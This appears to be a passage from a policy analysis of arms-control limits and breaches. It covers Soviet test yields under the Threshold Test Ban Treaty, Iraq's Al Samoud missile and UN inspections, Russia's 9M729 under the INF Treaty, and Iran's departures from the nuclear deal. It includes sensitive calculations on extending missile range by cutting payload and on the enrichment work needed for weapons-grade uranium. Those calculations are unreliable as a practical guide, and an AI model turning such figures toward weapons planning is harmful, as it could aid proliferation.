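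Those who believed the charge had an argument that did not depend on the bias correction. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any such correction an educated guess, but pointed out that analysts could still compare tests at the same site, which share the same bias. The largest explosions at Shagan River had become markedly bigger about two years after the treaty was signed. If the Soviet Union had already been testing at 150 kilotons, these bigger explosions must have exceeded the limit.

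But nobody had shown that the earlier tests were at the limit. By Sykes's later estimates, no test at Shagan River exceeded 120 kilotons between July 1973 and June 1979, so the Soviet Union could have increased its yields without breaking the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment also reported a suggestion that the Soviet Union had moved its high-yield testing from Novaya Zemlya to Shagan River. The comparison showed that yields had risen, but determining whether they had passed 150 kilotons required the bias correction.

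Seismologists had meanwhile found ways to estimate the correction from waves that travel near the surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. According to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, Otto Nuttli's work on one such wave led to wide acceptance of a correction of 0.30 to 0.40. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, which covered tests from 1976 to 1982, confirmed a large bias. Panels of government-supported scientists repeatedly recommended a bigger correction, and the government raised its figure several times.

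This made the case for a violation much weaker. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 still had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Statistical studies at Livermore concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

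Sykes later combined data from two types of seismic wave and found five Soviet tests between 1976 and mid-1988 with estimated yields above the limit: 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kilotons. He judged all five consistent with compliance, though he could not rule out an excess of 10 per cent or less. Such estimates were fragile. Sykes and colleagues had earlier estimated the largest of the five, the explosion of 27 October 1984, at 140 kilotons.

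### The allowance for slight breaches

A government can also exceed a yield limit by accident, because designers cannot predict a new device's yield exactly. In 1954 the American Bravo test produced more than twice the expected yield. The two sides therefore agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. The US government disclosed this understanding when it sent the treaty to the Senate in 1976.

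The understanding spares an honest state from having to design every test far below 150 kilotons, but it also gives a dishonest state an excuse. It does not define "slight" numerically, and seismic measurements cannot show whether an excess was intended. The Office of Technology Assessment recognised that a state could deliberately run one or two tests a little over the limit and, if caught, blame a faulty prediction. The allowance also renews each year, so between 1976 and 1988 it could have covered 12 to 24 tests. All five of Sykes's high estimates could therefore have been real excesses without amounting to a violation, provided they were accidental.

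A state that could already test large warheads at reduced yield would learn little more from a 165-kiloton explosion than from one at 150. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that negotiators should avoid setting a limit just below the most valuable tests. A small tolerance does little harm when a small excess is worth little, but it could allow most of what the treaty was meant to prevent if the limit is badly placed.

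The Reagan administration largely rejected distinctions between large and small breaches. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) wrote, "Strict compliance with all provisions of arms control agreements is fundamental," and added that his administration would accept nothing less. He complained that radioactive debris from Soviet tests was crossing borders, while acknowledging that it posed no calculable health risk and had no apparent military significance. He also listed the production of slightly more than the permitted 30 Backfire bombers a year. This position comes close to holding that all deliberate violations matter equally, because each is evidence of whether the other side keeps its word.

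This view has some merit, because governments that ignore every minor breach give a rival the series of precedents that Schelling warned about. But governments must identify a deliberate breach before they can treat it as proof of bad faith, and the test ban evidence could not establish that any breach had occurred, let alone an intentional one. The administration's own 1984 fact sheet also restated the allowance for slight excesses. The Office of Technology Assessment preferred the approach of domestic law, which distinguishes traffic tickets from felonies. It compared the limit to a 55 mph speed limit, where a test measured at 160 kilotons would be equivalent to driving at 58.7 mph, a speed at which police do not stop drivers. By that standard, a finding of likely violation would need an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons.

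The Reagan administration's response under the test ban was mild. It withheld ratification, citing poor verification, and kept its own tests within 150 kilotons. Its response on strategic weapons was stronger. In May 1986 Reagan cited the general pattern of Soviet violations as the main reason for ending American observance of the SALT limits, and that November the United States exceeded them by deploying one more bomber equipped for cruise missiles. This response was cumulative, but it combined breaches of several agreements, and the evidence for some breaches was much stronger than for others.

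### The 1988 experiments and the 1990 protocol

By then the administration wanted American equipment at the Soviet test site. It favoured CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

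CORRTEX was supposed to estimate yields to within a factor of 1.3, and American officials now wanted that accuracy. In 1974 they had considered a factor of two adequate, and at a lower level of confidence. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that they had chosen the new standard to fit the instrument, and argued that seismology could be equally accurate once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site with a few explosions of known yield.

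In December 1987 the administration told Congress that it would report on the treaty "at a later date", according to the Reagan Library (1987). A week later the two governments announced that the Soviet Union would allow CORRTEX measurements of one or two of its explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment thought Soviet willingness to permit calibration was itself evidence of compliance, because a better correction would apply to old tests as well as new ones.

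The American and Soviet governments agreed that each of the two explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment should yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Shagan River on 14 September. Neither government published the yields, but Sykes cites a *New York Times* report that the American and Soviet on-site measurements of the Soviet test gave 115 and 122 kilotons. Without a correction, the Nevada formula would have put a test of that size at between 320 and 340 kilotons. The experiment thus confirmed the bias between the two sites that seismologists had inferred from a distance.

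It did not remove the random error, and the United States asked for a new verification protocol before it would ratify the treaty. The protocol agreed in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's tests of 50 kilotons or more on site, and to record them at three designated seismic stations in the other's territory. The United States ratified the treaty that December, more than 16 years after signing it.

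The limit stayed at 150 kilotons, but the right to on-site measurement now began at 50 kilotons. To escape it, a state would have had to pass off an illegal test as one of less than 50 kilotons. Even with the old factor-of-two uncertainty, a 150-kiloton explosion has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being measured below 50 kilotons.

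## Missile range limits in Iraq and under the INF Treaty

Iraq had to admit inspectors at once because it had just lost a war, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union took 14 years to let each other measure a nuclear test on site. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. The resolution banned Iraqi ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km and created an inspectorate, UNSCOM, to supervise their destruction. UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

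Missiles with a shorter range remained legal, so Iraq could and did keep employing missile engineers. *UN Finds No Long-Range Iraqi Missiles* (Hanely, 2003) describes 150 km as the outer limit of a battlefield weapon.

### Building a 149 km missile

In 1993 Iraq began work on a liquid-fuelled missile, later named the Al Samoud, which used the engine of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The Al Samoud's declared range was 149 km, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

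The Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, and the CIA (2004) published its report. The group concluded that projects "nominally in compliance" with the limit had kept Iraq's missile scientists employed and its factories largely intact, leaving it able to move quickly to longer ranges if the restrictions ended. Rivals fear this result from threshold-hugging, although the group found no indication that Iraq had chosen its projects before 1998 for that purpose.

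At first the engineers had trouble reaching the range limit, so they cut the Al Samoud's payload from 300 kg to between 200 and 250 kg. In late 2001 a missile carrying 240 kg flew 151 km.

### Why the same missile can have several ranges

A ballistic missile burns its engine for a minute or so and then coasts like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the distance covered while the engine is burning, its greatest range is

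*R* = *v*² / *g*,

where *v* is its speed when the engine stops and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 150 km needs about 1.21 km per second. A range of 183 km, the longest that the Al Samoud's successor reached, needs 1.34, which is only a tenth faster.

The speed depends on how much of the missile's weight is propellant. In the simplest case,

*v* = *u* ln[(*E* + *P* + *F*) / (*E* + *P*)],

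where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *E* the weight of the empty missile, *P* the payload and *F* the propellant. The survey group's annex, the CIA's *Liquid-Propellant Missile Developments*, gives the original Al Samoud about 340 kg of empty weight and 944 kg of usable propellant, while warning that some of its figures are inconsistent. The table uses them to show roughly what happens to a missile that just reaches 150 km with a full payload.

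| Payload (kg) | Range (km) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 150 |
| 270 | 160 |
| 240 | 170 |
| 200 | 187 |

An army could thus take a lawful missile, remove a third of the payload and exceed the limit by a quarter. Adding fuel also extends the range. Iraq had used both methods during its war with Iran in the 1980s, when it turned the Soviet Scud into the Al Hussein. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons proliferation, reports that Iraq cut the explosive from 800 kg to 190 kg and added fuel, which raised the range from 280 km to 600 km. Engineers can also alter the range by changing when the engine shuts off. On later versions of the Al Samoud 2, the crew could preset the range from the launcher.

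UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) says that inspectors could easily classify a Scud or an Al Hussein, both of which far exceeded the 150 km limit. A missile near the limit required expert judgement. Range alone was not a sufficient test for a missile still in development, because its makers could later change the payload, fuel load or burn time.

The monitoring plan that the Security Council approved in Resolution 715 covered any system capable of more than 150 km "regardless of payload", so Iraq could not make a missile legal by promising to give it a heavy payload. The inspectors added a limit that they could check by measuring the missile. When Iraq proposed widening its new missile from 500 mm to 750 mm in 1994, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, replied that nobody needed such a wide missile for ranges under 150 km and set a maximum of 600 mm. UNSCOM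 also forbade Iraq to convert SA-2s into surface-to-surface missiles or to test their engines for longer burns. These rules served as anti-avoidance clauses, like the 1936 naval treaty's ban on small battleships.

Iraq never formally accepted the extra rules, but UNMOVIC credits them with preventing Iraq from developing banned missiles while inspectors were present. The survey group, however, says that Iraq secretly flight-tested a converted SA-2 in 1993 while UNSCOM inspectors were in the country, and resumed conversion work in 1997 before cancelling it the next year. Neither project produced a missile for the army.

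### The Al Samoud 2

The inspectors left in December 1998. In June 2001 the minister for military industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, approved a new version of the Al Samoud with a diameter of 760 mm. That more than doubled its cross-section and put it well over the 1994 limit.

Iraqi engineers told the survey group that the narrow missile was unstable. They said that wider missiles flew better and that a diameter of 760 mm let them reuse parts from a cruise missile. The survey group thought stability was more likely a pretext for carrying extra fuel, and its records of ground tests show much larger fuel loads. Until July 2000 the engineers filled the old missile with 210 litres of fuel and 360 of oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn. They later put up to 285 litres of fuel in it, and for the Al Samoud 2 they used about 370 litres of fuel and 605 of oxidiser. Both explanations could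 be true, since the old missile had performed badly.

More worryingly, UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) pointed out that two SA-2 engines would fit side by side in the wider body, which with longer tanks could have extended the range further. The inspectors found no evidence that Iraq was trying this. But Iraq had imported about 380 of these engines in breach of the UN arms embargo, and the survey group thought that was far more than the Al Samoud 2 immediately required.

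Flight tests began in August 2001, and the army received its first missiles that December. Thirteen of 40 test flights exceeded the 150 km limit, by no more than 20 miles (32 km), according to Hanely. The Washington Institute puts the longest flight at 183 km, 22 per cent over the limit. A second new missile, the solid-fuelled Al Fatah, exceeded the limit in 8 of 33 tests.

Although the overruns were small and repeated, they do not fit salami tactics very well, because Iraq conducted the tests while the inspectors were away and nobody outside the country could object. Iraq then reported the excess ranges itself in December 2002, in a declaration of more than 12,000 pages that the Council had demanded. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Yuri Fedotov, called this "an example of cooperation", as quoted in Green Left's *Blix disappoints Washington warmongers*.

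### The inspectors' ruling

On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Council that both missiles might be "prima facie cases of proscribed systems", according to the text in The Independent. UNMOVIC had already asked Iraq to stop flying them. Iraqi officials replied that the finished missiles would fly less than 150 km, because the test missiles had flown without the full weight of their warheads and guidance systems.

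The objection was reasonable on physical grounds, and Aaron Karp, an American missile expert whom Hanely interviewed, said the Iraqis "have a point". Its legal basis was weaker because the monitoring plan applied regardless of payload.

Blix put the question to a panel of experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States, which met in New York on 10 and 11 February. UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003) reported that the panel unanimously found that both declared variants of the Al Samoud 2 could exceed 150 km. The experts used Iraq's own data, and computer models supported their conclusion. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) therefore classed every variant as banned because the design was "inherently capable" of more than 150 km, even though 27 flights had stayed within the limit.

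Iraq gave the Al Fatah's range as 144 km, and the panel said it needed more data before it could judge the missile. The war began before UNMOVIC obtained any. The survey group later estimated by computer that the missile could reach 180 km, so it may well have been illegal too.

On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to begin destroying the Al Samoud 2 by 1 March. Iraq protested and then complied. By 17 March it had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads under supervision, according to the IAEA (2003), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* says three launchers had also been destroyed, and 25 missiles and six launchers remained. The survey group estimates that Iraq had most likely built 130 missiles in all.

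In UNMOVIC's oral report of 7 March, Blix called this "a substantial measure of disarmament". But Victor Mizin, a former inspector, told Hanely that the excess range "isn't particularly worrisome" and that the ban looked more like a political move. The Washington Institute noted that Iraq could already hit targets throughout Kuwait from its own territory with a missile that obeyed the limit. Still, Iraq was losing a weapon it had spent years developing, just before a war in which it would want to use it.

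A numerical limit alone would not have achieved this. UNMOVIC could enter the factories, call on outside experts and order the missiles destroyed, and American and British forces were gathering on Iraq's border. By Maass's criteria, the inspectors had a good chance of reversing the breach and little to lose by trying. Britain had neither advantage when it discovered, in its own dry dock, that the *Gorizia* was overweight.

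### "Further material breach"

The Council was meanwhile arguing over a much broader question. Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, found Iraq already in material breach of its obligations and offered it "a final opportunity to comply". It defined a "further material breach" as false statements or omissions in Iraq's weapons declaration, together with any failure to comply with the resolution and cooperate fully in carrying it out.

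Full cooperation was a discretionary standard because inspectors could count missiles and litres of fuel but had no measure of cooperation. Diplomats disagreed about whether an incomplete declaration was a breach by itself or only when accompanied by a failure to cooperate.

The resolution was also unclear about who would decide whether to use force. It required Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, to report any failure by Iraq to comply. The Council would then meet "to consider the situation", and the resolution recalled that the Council had warned Iraq of "serious consequences". It did not explicitly require a Council vote before anyone used force.

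Its supporters had disagreed about its meaning from the start. In a joint statement on the day of the vote, China, France and Russia said the inspectors would report a breach and the Council would then take a position. The US ambassador, John Negroponte, agreed the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity". But he added that a member state could also report a breach, and that the resolution would not stop any state from defending itself if the Council failed to act. The vague wording helped the resolution pass 15–0, but it postponed the argument until a breach arose.

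On 19 December Secretary of State Colin Powell said that omissions in Iraq's declaration had put it in another material breach. Most of the Council did not accept that one government could decide this. Blix reported the facts without saying whether they amounted to a material breach. When the missile panel finished its work in February, Negroponte said that Blix now had to recommend what to do about the violation, according to RFE/RL (2003). Blix dealt with the violation under the range limit by ordering Iraq to destroy the missiles, and he left governments to decide whether building them was a further material breach.

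The ruling that the missile was illegal led to its destruction. Judging whether Iraq was in further material breach was harder because a finding of breach was likely to lead to an invasion. Governments that opposed a war therefore had good reason to resist the finding even when they agreed that Iraq had broken rules.

By the Council's meeting of 7 March, the evidence supported both camps. Blix reported that Iraq had become more active since late January, but said that steps taken three or four months after the resolution could not be called "immediate" cooperation. Iraq still had not accounted for old stocks of anthrax and the nerve agent VX. According to the United Nations (2003) summary, some members asked for more time and stronger inspections, while others insisted that Iraq had made no strategic decision to comply. The first group judged Iraq by its recent progress and the second by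 what it had yet to do, and Resolution 1441 gave no way of choosing between these standards.

The United States, Britain and Spain had proposed a second resolution declaring that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. They later added a deadline of 17 March. France said it would veto the resolution, and the sponsors lacked the nine votes they needed in any case, so they withdrew it on the day of the deadline.

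Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had advised privately on 7 March that a second resolution was the "safest legal course", though a reasonable case could be made without one. Ten days later he stated publicly that the existing resolutions were sufficient. He argued that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire terms had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force, and that Resolution 1441 had required the Council only to discuss the breach. France and Russia rejected this view. The inspectors left on 18 March and the invasion began the next day. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003), chief inspector Blix recalled presenting his work programme on 19 March to the Council, which he said "naturally took no decision".

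Investigators' later findings did not fully vindicate either camp. The survey group concluded that Iraq had kept no Scud-type missiles after 1991, contrary to American and British suspicions. It also found designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, none of which had reached production. Huwaysh said that he had kept one copy of some of these designs and ordered the rest of the evidence destroyed to hide it from the inspectors. Leaving such work out of the declaration could fairly have counted as an omission under Resolution 1441. The governments that declared a breach were therefore partly right about Iraq's honesty but wrong about the weapons they had gone to war over.

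### Russia's 9M729 and the 500 km floor

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 also depended on missile range, but it had no inspector to rule on it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. They eliminated almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. Missiles with ranges below 500 km stayed legal, and so did longer-range missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The treaty's on-site inspections ended in 2001.

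A cruise missile flies under power like a small aircraft. The INF Treaty defined its range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. A 400 km test flight would therefore prove little about the missile's range, because it might land with half its fuel unused.

The treaty also allowed a party to test a cruise missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, over any distance. In November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had exploited this exception. By his account, Russia first flew the 9M729 missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. The long flights looked like permitted tests of a naval or air-launched weapon, and the short flights looked like tests of a permitted ground-launched one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile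 ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

If Coats was right, this was a covert breach made up of tests that each appeared lawful. Monitors could recognise it only by establishing that both launchers had fired the same missile. The United States never published the intelligence that led it to conclude they had.

Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After an American official named it publicly in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the 9M729 but said it complied with the treaty. In January 2019, Russian officers showed foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile container, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. They said this was 10 km less than the older 9M728's range because the new missile carried a heavier warhead.

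By that account, Russia was threshold-hugging, with a missile 4 per cent below the limit. The explanation was physically plausible, since a heavier payload shortens range, but visitors could not check it by looking at a container. American officials stayed away and said a static display could not show how far a missile would fly. The treaty's only forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, could not overrule either party.

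The United States raised the matter privately with Russia in 2013 and publicly found a violation in July 2014, without naming the missile. It held meetings of the commission in 2016 and 2017, imposed sanctions on the missile's manufacturer and began research on a missile of its own. The treaty allowed such research as long as the missile was not flight-tested. Russia still deployed the 9M729 and made counter-accusations, mainly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

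In December 2018 the United States, with NATO's support, declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. In February 2019 the United States suspended its own obligations and gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. Russia then suspended its obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, five years after the first public finding of a violation.

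The breach was probably not the only reason for leaving. When President Trump announced the plan in October 2018, he also complained that China, which was not a party, could build the missiles the treaty denied to the United States. Withdrawal did not remove the 9M729, but it freed the United States from the limit. On 18 August 2019, the US military flew a cruise missile more than 500 km from a ground launcher in California.

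## Iran's conduct at and beyond the nuclear deal's limits, 2016–2025

In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran mostly kept to the limits from January 2016 until mid-2019, a year after the United States left the deal. It usually announced in advance that it would exceed a limit, gave its reasons and let inspectors measure the result, whereas Russia denied that its missile broke the INF Treaty. By June 2025 Iran held enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for about ten nuclear weapons, if enriched further.

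### The limits and what they were for

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind of atom that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons need about 90.

The enrichment limits were meant to lengthen *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that it was two to three months before the deal and about 12 months under it. Breakout time does not include the later work of turning the uranium from gas into metal, shaping a core and fitting it with explosives.

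The deal's *Annex I* contains the main limits.

| Subject | Limit | Duration | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium stock | 300 kg of gas, containing 202.8 kg of uranium | 15 years | Keep Iran well short of the material for one weapon |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years | Allow reactor fuel but nothing close to weapons grade |
| Centrifuges at Natanz | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1 | 10 years | Slow enrichment down |
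| Advanced centrifuges | Small-scale research, without keeping the enriched uranium | About 10 years | Delay the switch to faster machines |
| Fordow, an underground site | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years | Keep enrichment out of a place that is hard to bomb |
| Heavy water | Needs "estimated" at 130 tonnes, later 90 | 15 years | Restrict the plutonium route to a weapon |

The deal's limits on enriched uranium and centrifuges reinforced each other. The Arms Control Association's *The Impact* (2019) estimated that one weapon would take at least 1,050 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, so the permitted stock was less than a third of that amount. Iran would have had to make the rest with the 5,060 slow centrifuges the deal allowed.

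Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, which leaves plutonium in the spent fuel. Iran's unfinished reactor at Arak, as first designed, could have produced enough plutonium for about two warheads a year. Heavy water does not affect breakout time as defined here.

### Close to the limits, 2016–2019

In February 2016 Iran had exactly 5,060 centrifuges installed at Natanz, according to IAEA findings reproduced by The Iran Primer. The negotiators had expected this kind of threshold-hugging because they had agreed which machines Iran would keep.

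Iran's uranium stock also came close to the limit until the parties changed how they counted it. About 100 kg of enriched uranium had stuck in the equipment of a plant at Esfahan. In January 2017 the parties' joint commission ruled that this material would not count if Iran flushed the equipment with depleted uranium and built nothing that could recover it (*Decision of the Joint Commission*, 2017). VOA's *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting With Limit* reported that the official stock was 101.7 kg by 18 February, half the limit. Counting the 99.9 kg left in the equipment would have brought it to 201.6 kg, 1.2 kg below the limit. Because all the parties had agreed to the new rule, Iran had not breached the limit or presented the others with a fait accompli.

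Iran exceeded the deal's 130-tonne heavy-water figure twice. On 17 February 2016 the IAEA measured 130.9 tonnes, 0.7 per cent over. Inspectors had already sealed 20 tonnes for export, which left the country within a week.

The second overrun was smaller but caused more trouble. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) recorded 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, expressed concern to Iran on 2 November, and six days later the stock was 130.1 tonnes. Iran's plant could make 16 tonnes a year, so the excess was about two days' production.

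The American envoy, Laura Holgate, insisted that 130 tonnes of heavy water was a limit and that Iran had to deliver any excess to a foreign buyer. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that the deal only estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes. "Who is the native English speaker to tell me what estimated means?" he asked, as quoted in Ynetnews' *US, Iran clash over heavy water limits*. He had a point about the drafting, since the same annex uses firmer wording for enriched uranium gas, allowing "no more than 300 kg".

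Iran then shipped 11 tonnes of heavy water to Oman for later sale. This calmed the dispute but did not settle whether 130 tonnes was a limit or whether unsold stock abroad counted towards it. In February 2017 Iran had 124.2 tonnes at home and 11 tonnes in Oman, a total of 135.2 tonnes.

The rules on centrifuge research were also vague. The Washington Institute's *Iran’s Six Potential Nuclear Steps* says the deal's main text left the detailed limits to a plan that was never officially published and accuses Iran of exploiting the gap. In April 2019, for example, President Hassan Rouhani ordered the installation of 20 advanced IR-6 centrifuges at Natanz.

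### Five announced steps, May 2019 to January 2020

After the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, Iran waited until 8 May 2019 for Europe to make up for the lost trade. That day, Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced in *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019) that Iran would no longer observe the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. The council gave the remaining parties 60 days to help with banking and oil sales. If they did, Iran would resume the suspended commitments; if not, it would suspend others "step by step".

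The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) put Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 205.0 kg on 1 July, about 1 per cent over the limit. Iran blamed the United States, which in May had revoked the sanctions waivers that let Iran ship its surplus abroad, but the Arms Control Association pointed out that Iran could have diluted the surplus instead. Iran also renounced the 130-tonne limit on heavy water in May. Its heavy-water stock was 125.5 tonnes in August, according to Metzler (2019), in *UN Atomic Watchdog*, and did not exceed the limit until November.

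In July, as its second step, Iran renounced the 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment. On 8 July IAEA monitors confirmed that Iran had exceeded the limit, and Iran put the level at about 4.5 per cent.

In September Iran suspended its commitments on centrifuge research. Over the next two months, according to Erästö's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, inspectors found that Iran was testing 14 types of centrifuge with uranium gas, including some that the deal did not mention, and planned to keep the enriched uranium the tests produced. They also found that Iran had begun making centrifuge parts from carbon fibre that the IAEA was not monitoring.

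As its fourth step, Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. This alarmed Western governments because Iran had built the site in secret, and they suspected it was for making weapons-grade uranium. Brookings nevertheless called the step largely symbolic, because Fordow had room for so few centrifuges.

On 5 January 2020 Iran announced its fifth and final step away from the deal. It would no longer limit its number of centrifuges, enrichment level, stock of enriched uranium or research, and would base the programme only on its "technical needs". Inspections would continue as before. The announcement came two days after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, but Iran had already planned a fifth step before the strike.

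Iran had now renounced all the deal's operating limits, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing without further announcements. The stock rose from 372.3 kg in November 2019 to 2,105.4 kg in August 2020, ten times the limit, according to IAEA figures quoted by Crisis Group. The Arms Control Association estimated that this was enough for at least two weapons if enriched much further. Iran was still enriching to no more than 4.5 per cent.

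### 20 per cent, 60 per cent and fewer inspections

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's earlier work on nuclear weapons. Parliament responded with a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent and to end the extra inspections if sanctions relief did not come within two months. Rouhani's government opposed the law but carried it out. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent at Fordow on 4 January 2021.

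On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the deal's monitoring measures and the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gave inspectors wider access. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but they lost access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Cameras kept recording in some places, but Iran withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The IAEA could no longer be sure how many centrifuges Iran had built.

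Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, a few days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. A month later the IAEA estimated that Iran had 2.4 kg of this material. The agency treats about 42 kg as enough for one weapon after further enrichment, and Iran passed that amount in the spring of 2022. The stock reached 182.3 kg in October 2024 and 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. By then Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium in all, nearly 49 times the deal's limit.

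The table brings these events together, using IAEA figures for the amounts. The last two columns are judgements.

| Date | Limit | Amount or action | Reversible? | Effect on breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Heavy water, 130 t | 130.9 t | Yes, within a week | None |
| November 2016 | Heavy water, 130 t | 130.1 t | Yes, within two weeks | None |
| July 2019 | Uranium stock, 202.8 kg | 205.0 kg | Yes, in days or weeks | Negligible at first |
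| July 2019 | Enrichment, 3.67% | About 4.5% | Yes, in days or weeks | Very small |
| September 2019 | Centrifuge research | More and newer machines, with the product kept | The machines, but not the knowledge | Small at first, large later |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow | Enrichment resumed | Yes | Small at first |
| November 2019 | Heavy water, 130 t | 131.5 t | Yes | None |
| January 2020 | All remaining operating limits | Renounced | Yes | None until the stock grew |
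| January 2021 | Enrichment, 3.67% | 20% | The material, but not the experience | Large |
| February 2021 | Extra monitoring | Ended | Access, but not the missing records | None directly, but less warning |
| April 2021 | Enrichment, 3.67% | 60% | The material, but not the experience | Very large once the stock grew |
| June 2025 | Uranium stock, 202.8 kg at up to 3.67% | 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg at 60% | The material, by dilution or export | Down to days |

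### Why 60 per cent mattered so much more than 4.5

Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes nearly all the work needed to reach 90 per cent, because most of the effort goes into removing unwanted uranium-238 atoms at the start.

In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If none of these are lost, enriching the uranium to 3.67 per cent means removing all but about 191 atoms. About 156 atoms are left at 4.5 per cent, 35 at 20 per cent and 12 at 60 per cent, and removing four more gives weapons-grade uranium.

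Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

*S* = *P V*(*p*) + *W V*(*w*) − *F V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)].

*P*, *W* and *F* are the weights of the enriched product, the waste and the uranium fed in, and *p*, *w* and *f* are their uranium-235 fractions. The next table applies the formula to 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, roughly one weapon's worth, with 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste. The last column assumes that Iran uses only the 5,060 centrifuges the deal allowed, that each does one unit of work a year, and that rearranging them takes no time.

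| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work already done | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,456 kg | 0% | 11.4 months |
| 3.67% | 665 kg | 64% | 4.1 months |
| 4.5% | 534 kg | 69% | 3.5 months |
| 20% | 114 kg | 90% | 33 days |
| 60% | 38 kg | 98% | 8 days |

Going from 3.67 to 4.5 per cent enrichment saves Iran about two weeks, and only if it already has more than 500 kg of the material. In July 2019 it had 205 kg. Going from 4.5 to 60 per cent saves more than three months, even with the old centrifuges.

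Iran also had much faster centrifuges by the time it built up a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, told Congress that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

The 3.67 per cent limit gave little protection unless Iran also had a small stock and few centrifuges, because uranium at that level has already undergone almost two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. Conversely, 2.4 kg of uranium at 60 per cent was a much more serious breach of the enrichment limit than 4.5 per cent had been, but it was far too little for a weapon.

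### Iran's legal case

Iran said the deal entitled it to stop observing the limits. Paragraph 26 records Iran's statement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 allows any party to do the same if the deal's dispute process fails to resolve its complaint and that party "deems" the problem to be "significant non-performance". The complaining party therefore judges for itself whether the other side's conduct meets this standard.

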